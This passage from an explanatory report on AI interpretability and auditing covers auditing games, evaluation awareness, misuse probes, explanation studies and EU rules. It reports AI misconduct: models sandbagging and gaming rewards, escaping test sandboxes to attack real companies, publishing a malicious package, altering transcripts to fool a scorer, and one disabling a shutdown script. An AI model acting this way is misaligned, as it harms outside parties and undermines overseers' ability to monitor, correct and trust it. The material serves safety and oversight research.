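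Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which Claude checked each description against the text and its likely continuations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the check throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Claude couldn't verify claims about the model's inner state, so these earned no reward or penalty, though they are often the claims an auditor cares about most.

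### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The activations differed even on the first few tokens of random text, and steering with that difference made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. A fault that develops gradually over a long and varied training run might leave no such trace. But red teams can also train a model to resist auditors, as in the sandbagging game, which may make a planted fault harder to find than an accidental one.

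*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma made a coding error because of misleading parameter names. AI agents searched for such behaviour, edited the prompts and ran the model 30 times on each version to measure what changed. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE than with the transcript alone, although the researchers had chosen these tools because they had helped in auditing games. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated that the feature had caused the behaviour.

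Most of these behaviours were simpler than the ones auditors worry about, and the test covered causes rather than beliefs. An NLA might still reveal a suspicion that a transcript doesn't show. But Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. Some of them work at Anthropic, which uses the tools in its own audits.

Finding a fault also doesn't repair it. AuditBench counts an audit as a success once the auditor has named the behaviour, and doesn't test whether anyone can remove it. The sandbagging game showed that repair can be easier than detection. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors couldn't tell from an improvement alone which models had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that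 developers use such training for now even without evidence of sandbagging, though they warn that it may work less well on a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons.

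## Records from real systems: release audits, monitors and incident investigations

In an auditing game, the team that planted the fault can tell the auditors whether they found it. Nobody can do that for a model that a developer is about to release. The evidence from real systems is developers' reports of what they read in their own models and, less often, what they did about it.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

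The best-known case is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the figures from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it said it suspected a test. The model could therefore behave well in general, or only when it thinks it is being tested.

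Anthropic's researchers steered the model using pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They calculated the difference between the activations for the two sentences and subtracted a multiple of it as the model worked. This made the model mention tests less often. It misbehaved in 0 to 5% of scenarios under most settings, but in as many as 8 to 9% with some of these directions. Random directions had neither effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the change.

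Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe this as a broken evaluation that interpretability researchers fixed, and put the rate of misaligned behaviour at roughly 8%. That figure is the top of the range, and the highest of many results tends to be partly luck. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still show no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios about once in 20 tries. If each setting used about 100 scenarios, 8% is clearly higher than the original zero, but 1 or 2% is hard to distinguish from it.

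In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that the difference between a single pair of prompts was enough to steer the model here, and his team's post adds that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The task was also easier than correcting a medical answer. The researchers only had to weaken the model's recognition of one thing, so the steering direction didn't need to contain a right answer. They could also accept some damage to the replies, because they were using the edit to measure the model's behaviour rather than repair it, and no customer would ever use the steered model.

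The result didn't stop the release. Even in the worst setting, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of cases. Anthropic's researchers concluded that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and that the model wasn't scheming. This explanation is fairly benign, but the score of zero was still too optimistic for users whose requests don't look like tests.

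### What later system cards report

Later Claude models have recognised tests at least as readily as Sonnet 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests even when it never mentioned them in writing. In April 2026 the news site Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, seemed more aware of tests than Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.2 can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, according to its November 2026 system card. A newer model may therefore suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, where Sonnet 4.5 would have done so.

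System cards had also described milder versions of behaviour that later caused real harm. Anthropic gives two examples in its September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched recklessly for users' credentials. Even so, Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning that its models would attack real companies' systems. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

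Amodei expected interpretability to be most valuable in situations that nobody had thought to test, like this one. Anthropic had been using interpretability in release audits since 2025, so the missed warning is some evidence that such audits can't yet predict behaviour outside the tests. It doesn't show that interpretability would have missed the behaviour in a test of this situation.

Anthropic has changed its plans for safety reasons several times, but the reasons it published cite evidence other than readings of a model's internals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Researchers could see both problems in its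 output. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and its checks flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. That concern is about the whole field, and no published account seems to attribute this or any other delayed release to a reading of a model's activations.

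### Probes on live traffic

Readings have had a more direct effect in monitoring, where software acts on them many times a day. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described how they developed Gemini's misuse probes. Their main obstacle was that probes trained on short messages did badly on long ones.

For example, suppose each token in a harmful 20-token request scores 0.9. If a user puts the request in a 10,000-token document whose other tokens score 0.05, the average falls from 0.9 to about 0.05, almost the same as without the request. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the request. But if every harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring high by chance, about 10% of harmless documents of that length will raise a false alarm.

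Kramár and colleagues designed new probes for long inputs, including one called multimax that relies on the highest-scoring tokens. These probes handled the length but weren't reliable on every new kind of input. The researchers also tested probes on multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and prompts that attackers had adapted to the probe. Probes were broadly reliable only when they had both a suitable design and varied training data, much as Ying and colleagues found for truth probes. Pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text gave the best accuracy for little computation.

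Anthropic took a similar approach in the same month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which classifiers that use little computation screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to classifiers that use more. The system combines linear probes on Claude's activations with classifiers that read the text. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a text classifier that reads every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and the researchers report strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work on almost any harmful question.

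Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the 0.05% refusal rate is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Sensitivity in real use is much harder to measure because nobody knows how many harmful requests went unflagged. Testers' attacks give some idea of it, but only for the methods they tried.

### How many flags are right

Like the clinic's flags for emergencies, a misuse monitor's flags become less reliable as the cases it looks for become rarer. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the prevalence (the share of messages that really are harmful), then

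share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The table shows this for 100,000 messages and a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. The 6% prevalence matches the share of hazards among the real patient messages that Basu and colleagues used. Attempts to misuse a popular chatbot are likely to be much rarer.

| | 6% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 6,000 | 100 |
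| Harmful messages flagged | 5,400 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 4,700 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 53% | 1.8% |

About half of the same monitor's flags are correct in the clinic, compared with about one in 56 on the chatbot. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half its flags to be correct at 0.1% prevalence. An AUROC measured on a balanced test set does not show this problem.

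How much this matters depends on what the software does with a flag. If it refused every flagged message at 0.1% prevalence, it would refuse 55 harmless messages for each harmful one. If it passes flagged messages to a second classifier instead, users notice nothing, and the second classifier runs on only 5,085 of the 100,000 messages. That cuts the compute spent on reading text by a factor of about 20, which is why cascades of this kind are so efficient.

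Suppose the second classifier also has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It flags 81 of the 90 harmful messages and about 250 of the harmless ones, so about a quarter of the messages that both classifiers flag are harmful. Assuming unrelated mistakes is optimistic, since a request disguised as homework might fool both. The assumption is more plausible if one classifier is a probe and the other sees only text, because the probe reads the model's internal activations.

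Even when a system's error rates are very low, most of its refusals can be mistaken if attacks are rare. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic produces 500 refusals in a million exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attack and the system caught them all, only ten of those refusals would be justified. But many developers would accept 490 mistaken refusals in a million exchanges to stop ten serious attacks.

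### Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic searched its own records and announced three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. In each one, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulated exercise without internet access, but a misconfigured environment let the model reach real systems.

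Anthropic found these incidents by reading text. Its initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and omitted some that it should have included. A wider search scanned 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Researchers examined the models' internals only when they wanted to know why the models had acted as they did.

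In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly called the environment a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' statements. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

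The researchers used several methods to reach this conclusion. One was resampling, in which they cut the transcript off at some point, edited the evidence in it, and had the model continue it many times.

| Test on Mythos 5 | Uses activations? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history | No | Copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems; the original did so about 1% of the time |
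| Add signs that the target is real, just before the model commits to its plan | No | Statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time |
| State outright that the system is real | No | The model never went ahead by the original route |
| Describe a question about harm as a private note | No | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
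| Read the activations with two interpretability tools | Yes | Weak signs that some statements were more confident than the model's internal state, or inconsistent with it |

One of the two tools was a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The other, the template lens or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of texts. Anthropic treats a concept as meaningfully supported when both tools indicate it. Using both helps because NLA output contains made-up details and the T-lens only scores single words. The researchers still said the results were hard to interpret with confidence.

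The argument relies mostly on the behavioural experiments. They show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence as real, and that stronger evidence changed what it wrote much more than what it did. Another experiment suggests that the model continued partly because of its own earlier turns. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed. None of these experiments required access to the model's activations, but they did require the ability to run it again.

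Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is understandable, but written reasoning misled the company in July. The later investigation corrected the error mainly by checking what the model wrote against what it did.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated, but it caught the others. So written reasoning can mislead a monitor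 as well as an investigator. But other monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, so this miss doesn't by itself show that a developer needs to read activations.

### An investigation without internals

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's incident together. According to Henry, they spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the AI agents had used. Henry didn't find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own 51-page report. Their absence makes it unlikely that the model's internals played any important part in the investigation, though someone may have looked at them.

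The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed that a scorer would read them and had researched how to alter or delete them. METR found some false content in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. The investigators also couldn't question the main model, a research model that OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

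Henry thinks the incident shows a need for sensors that don't rely on what agents write. That is reasonable for a monitor that runs while the agent is acting. Such sensors help less in a later investigation, because developers don't normally store every activation, so investigators recover them by running the model on the saved transcript. If an agent has altered the transcript, investigators get the activations for the altered text. Anthropic didn't face this problem, since it found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence.

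The two investigations suggest that being unable to rerun the model limited METR more than lacking interpretability tools did. Anthropic's strongest findings came from rerunning Mythos 5 with changed evidence. Acting earlier might not have required reading the model's internals either. OpenAI said that if its monitor of written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

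In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested, and reading the models' internals might settle the dispute.

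Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident also leaves open whether newer models do less harm because they recognize the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Researchers could repeat the test while steering the models away from recognizing the simulation, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. If the harmful actions became more common, awareness would explain at least part of the improvement.

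### Which decisions a reading changed

A finding about a model can be correct and interesting without changing what anyone does. The table separates the two for the main cases.

| Case | Main evidence | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of tests | Written reasoning, then steering | Revised its view of the test results and released the model |
| Opus 4.6 answering in the wrong language | Odd replies, then an NLA | Traced the fault to training examples |
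| Misuse of Gemini and Claude | Probes, together with text classifiers | Screened live traffic |
| Mythos Preview exploiting its rewards | Visible output | Discarded three days of training |
| Claude's attacks on real systems | Transcripts and resampling, with weak support from activations | Withdrew its July explanation and added new tests |

After the attacks, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and external security tests of unreleased models, and built classifiers that block attempts to escape from a test. It announced these changes on 31 August, while the analysis of the models' activations was still under way, so the analysis can't have been the reason for them. Live monitoring is the only row where a reading regularly leads to immediate action.

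None of these records shows what would have happened if nobody had read the model's internals. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the model had already written in most scenarios that it suspected a test, so the researchers had reason to distrust the score before they steered the model. More realistic scenarios might have revealed the same misbehaviour. With Opus 4.6, someone might have found the faulty examples by searching the training data for replies in a different language from their prompts. A text classifier might have caught the misuse that a probe caught, but it would have used more compute.

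Developers also choose which cases to publish, and a reading that wasted researchers' time is less likely to appear in a system card than one that solved a problem. A developer could get better evidence by recording its provisional decision before anyone looks at the activations, then noting whether the reading changed it. It could also give two teams the same model before release and allow only one to use interpretability. Even a few such comparisons would show more about the value of readings than a longer list of successes.

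### Why two laboratories redirected their research

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think interpretability has already been useful for safety. But they think the useful results came from very incomplete understanding, and near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", by which they meant the behaviours of large models acting over long periods in complex settings.

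The team's experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and later decided that this had taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned much more from specific tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where linear probes did better than SAEs. They concluded that SAEs can suggest explanations nobody had thought of, but that probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

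The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and picks a proxy task, which can be measured on current models and should reflect progress on that problem. It then tries the simplest method first, whether or not that method uses activations. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need more complex tools.

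Some researchers think this approach gives up too much. One reader replied to the post that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have achieved if they had only considered plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the largest discoveries and want some of the field to continue it. But they argue that it already attracts too many researchers, because many people enjoy it most.

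Anthropic's team announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, along with new ways of describing how models think. Unlike DeepMind's team, which had stressed the disappointing results of its earlier methods, Lindsey stresses growing demand. Developers need to explain incidents such as Claude's attacks, and those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

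Lindsey also worries that written reasoning, one of the easiest ways to monitor a model, will reveal less than it did. Training on that reasoning could make this worse, because it might teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training, but discovered in 2026 that it had done it accidentally in a fraction of its runs. The Mythos 5 incident shows a different weakness, because the model's reasoning was readable but misrepresented the evidence.

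Lindsey's team is therefore concentrating on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. To trace causes, it will need better tools than those Karvonen and colleagues tested, which almost never identified the cause of a model's behaviour.

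## Experiments with people: does an explanation help them catch errors?

The people who read Claude's activations in audits and investigations were specialists. A nurse who receives a draft reply with a note about the model's internals has much less time and training for interpreting it. For the note to make patients safer, she has to overrule wrong drafts without overruling right ones. Accepting wrong drafts is a form of over-reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as relying on a language model beyond what its abilities warrant. Researchers have rarely tested readings of activations on ordinary users, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation.

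### A model with nothing hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. In its shortest version, the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula.

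People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by adopting them. The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

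One possible cause of the harm was anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who knew the formula guessed high. But transparency still did harm when the researchers dropped this step in the fourth experiment. The harm largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, which suggests that the formula had overloaded people with information and drawn their attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, where transparency made no difference, people had estimated every price before they saw the model.

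### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and an AI model estimated the likelihood of pneumonia and two other causes. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs.

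| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have reversed more than half of the original loss or made it slightly worse.

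In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before they can use it. Many may not have recognised a highlighted bone as a warning. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A clinician who assumes that a model is sound may think an odd heatmap means it has detected something subtle.

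Heatmaps have added little for specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant.

### Explaining a model or building a simpler one

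Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that hospitals should rigorously validate AI systems instead of relying on explanations for decisions about individual patients. Clinicians often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring AI systems, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks.

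Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already proposed using models simple enough for people to read directly instead. She argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. It may also leave out too much. In one of her examples, the heatmap for why a photo might show a husky looks almost the same as the one for why it might show a flute.

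Rudin also denies that simple models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate.

The apartment experiments are a problem for Rudin's proposal, because people missed the pricing formula's mistakes even though it was the kind of model she recommends. But the researchers could see how much the formula added per bathroom, so they realised where it would fail and built their test apartment around that. A readable model may therefore help testers even when it doesn't help users. It's also unclear how to apply Rudin's advice to a clinic's chatbot, since a model made of three rules can't generate a reply to a patient. Steerling-8B,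 which has a layer of named concepts, is one attempt at a more readable language model, but it did badly at triage.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations against Ghassemi and other critics. They think the problem with explanations of individual cases mostly concerns images, where a highlighted kidney doesn't show whether the model recognised a kidney. If an explanation names a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether those should matter. They also see no need to choose between explanations and clinical trials, since an explanation may expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They recommend training to counter users' biases, and note that nobody abandons significance tests because researchers misuse them. Better training might well have helped Jabbour's clinicians, but someone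 would have to test that.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap and may also be more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 US adults a fictional assistant's answers to eight factual questions, chosen because most people had got them wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. In both experiments, half the answers were wrong.

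| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
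| Palod and colleagues | Summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Because the increase was larger for right answers, overall accuracy rose from about 45% to 48%, even though people caught fewer errors. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, explanations would have raised accuracy by about nine points. A clinic that measured only overall accuracy could approve an explanation that makes dangerous errors harder to catch.

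Links to sources worked better. When answers came without an explanation, adding links cut the share of wrong answers people accepted by ten percentage points, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Contradictions also helped people catch errors. They accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

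Acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54% when people were shown written reasoning, so Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that such reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The rate was lowest, at 47%, among people shown arguments for and against, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance.

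The participants' ratings are better evidence of undue trust. People most often said they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they had read arguments for that answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said so least often when they had read the reasoning the first model wrote. An explanation can thus make people feel they understand a model without showing them much about how it works.

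### Where explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations clearly helped. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw ChatGPT's explanations scored 72.5%, better than the 60% they would have got by always following the AI. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%, compared with 27.5%). Explanations by human experts raised the score only to 55.5%.

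The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing shape in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing the explanation barely changed their accuracy but made the students more confident. In a larger experiment with 100 students, adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities did not improve on showing the AI's answer alone.

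It may be easier to compare a written explanation with a written argument than with a pattern of shapes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify the answer. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an explanation, whereas someone with a factual question has to consult other sources. But a visual puzzle also contains everything needed, so checking the explanation must be easy as well as possible. The puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes needed help counting the shapes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

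The LSAT result also needs to be replicated. Each group had 20 students, and the measure of error correction is based on four wrong answers, so a few revealing explanations could have produced much of the gain. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction. This looks like a copying mistake, so the significance of the error-correction result is uncertain.

Two other results suggest that explanations can help when they give people something to compare with their own judgement. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments with non-experts in which showing similar cases improved accuracy but highlighting important inputs did not. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved them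 towards the right answer, apparently because it made them reconsider their own answer.

### Eight experts with a steering tool

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers as they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an object made CLIP misidentify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job. Participants saw a list of sparse autoencoder features that contributed to each answer and could use sliders to weaken or strengthen each feature's activation.

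All eight participants corrected CLIP's answers in both tasks. Before they could steer the model, those who strongly trusted the explanations did so because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six participants based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes, which is a better reason. However, one participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without working out what it was, and only one of the eight understood what the sliders did to the activations.

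The interviews show how experts approach such a tool, but they can't show how well it works. The interface displayed the correct label, so participants didn't have to detect the errors and could keep adjusting features until the output matched. Both faults were easy to see in the images. Participants always worked without steering first, so practice may explain some of the change in their reasoning. Nobody tested whether the fixes worked on other images. Even with a perfect design, eight successes out of eight would be weak evidence of reliability, because if only 70% of such experts could fix the faults, all eight people in a group would still succeed about once in 17 tries.

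Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had measured how steering affects users. One tested the usability of a tool with 12 people. In the other, researchers steered a model to express emotions and asked 190 people whether they could perceive those emotions, but not whether they could catch the model's mistakes.

### From explanations to activations

Results on ordinary explanations only partly apply to readings of activations. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer usually defends that answer, but a probe's reading can contradict it, as it did for the pregnant patient. Such a warning should make the nurse doubt the draft more, so it may not increase acceptance the way explanations tend to. The greater danger is that she ignores the warning, or that false alarms lead her to change good replies.

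The closest comparison may be with signs of uncertainty, such as highlighting the words a model was least sure of. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises mixed results from earlier experiments. In one, highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but didn't reliably help people trust the model when they should. Cohen and colleagues found that showing people ChatGPT's probabilities didn't improve their LSAT scores, partly because ChatGPT was often very confident in its wrong answers. A probe trained to detect errors might do better in such cases.

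Information overload is likely to be a problem here too, because a long list of active features would distract a nurse at least as much as a pricing formula distracted people from an apartment. A short flag is more like the message about bathrooms, which helped. Natural language autoencoders carry a different risk, because their descriptions are as fluent as ordinary explanations and often contain invented details. Even an accurate reading can fail if the user doesn't know what a bad sign looks like, as with the clinicians who overlooked highlighted bones.

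A clinic could test whether warnings and explanations help nurses catch errors by randomly giving them the draft alone, the draft with a probe's warning, or the draft with a warning and a medical reason they can check. Another group could receive warnings from a text-only classifier for comparison. Some drafts would have to be correct, so that the clinic could count how often nurses make a correct draft wrong as well as how often they fix a wrong one. The result would depend on how nurses respond to the warnings as well as on the probe's accuracy. If the probe flags 90% of wrong drafts but nurses act on only half of those flags, the clinic corrects 45% of the wrong drafts.

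## How to assess a safety framework that relies on interpretability

A clinic can run a trial like that on its own nurses, but regulators and AI developers have to write rules for many systems at once, often before those systems exist. They must also decide how much to rely on the ability to read a model's activations. Most current frameworks rely on it less than the debate about them suggests.

### What the law requires

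The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for triaging emergency patients, so the category could cover the clinic's chatbot. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can detect and address malfunctions, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, override its output, and stop it.

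Neither article requires anyone to read activations. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help an overseer understand the output. Orgad and colleagues write that the Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems" and cite Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. That explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it doesn't have to describe the computation inside the model.

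The Act originally applied Articles 13 and 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

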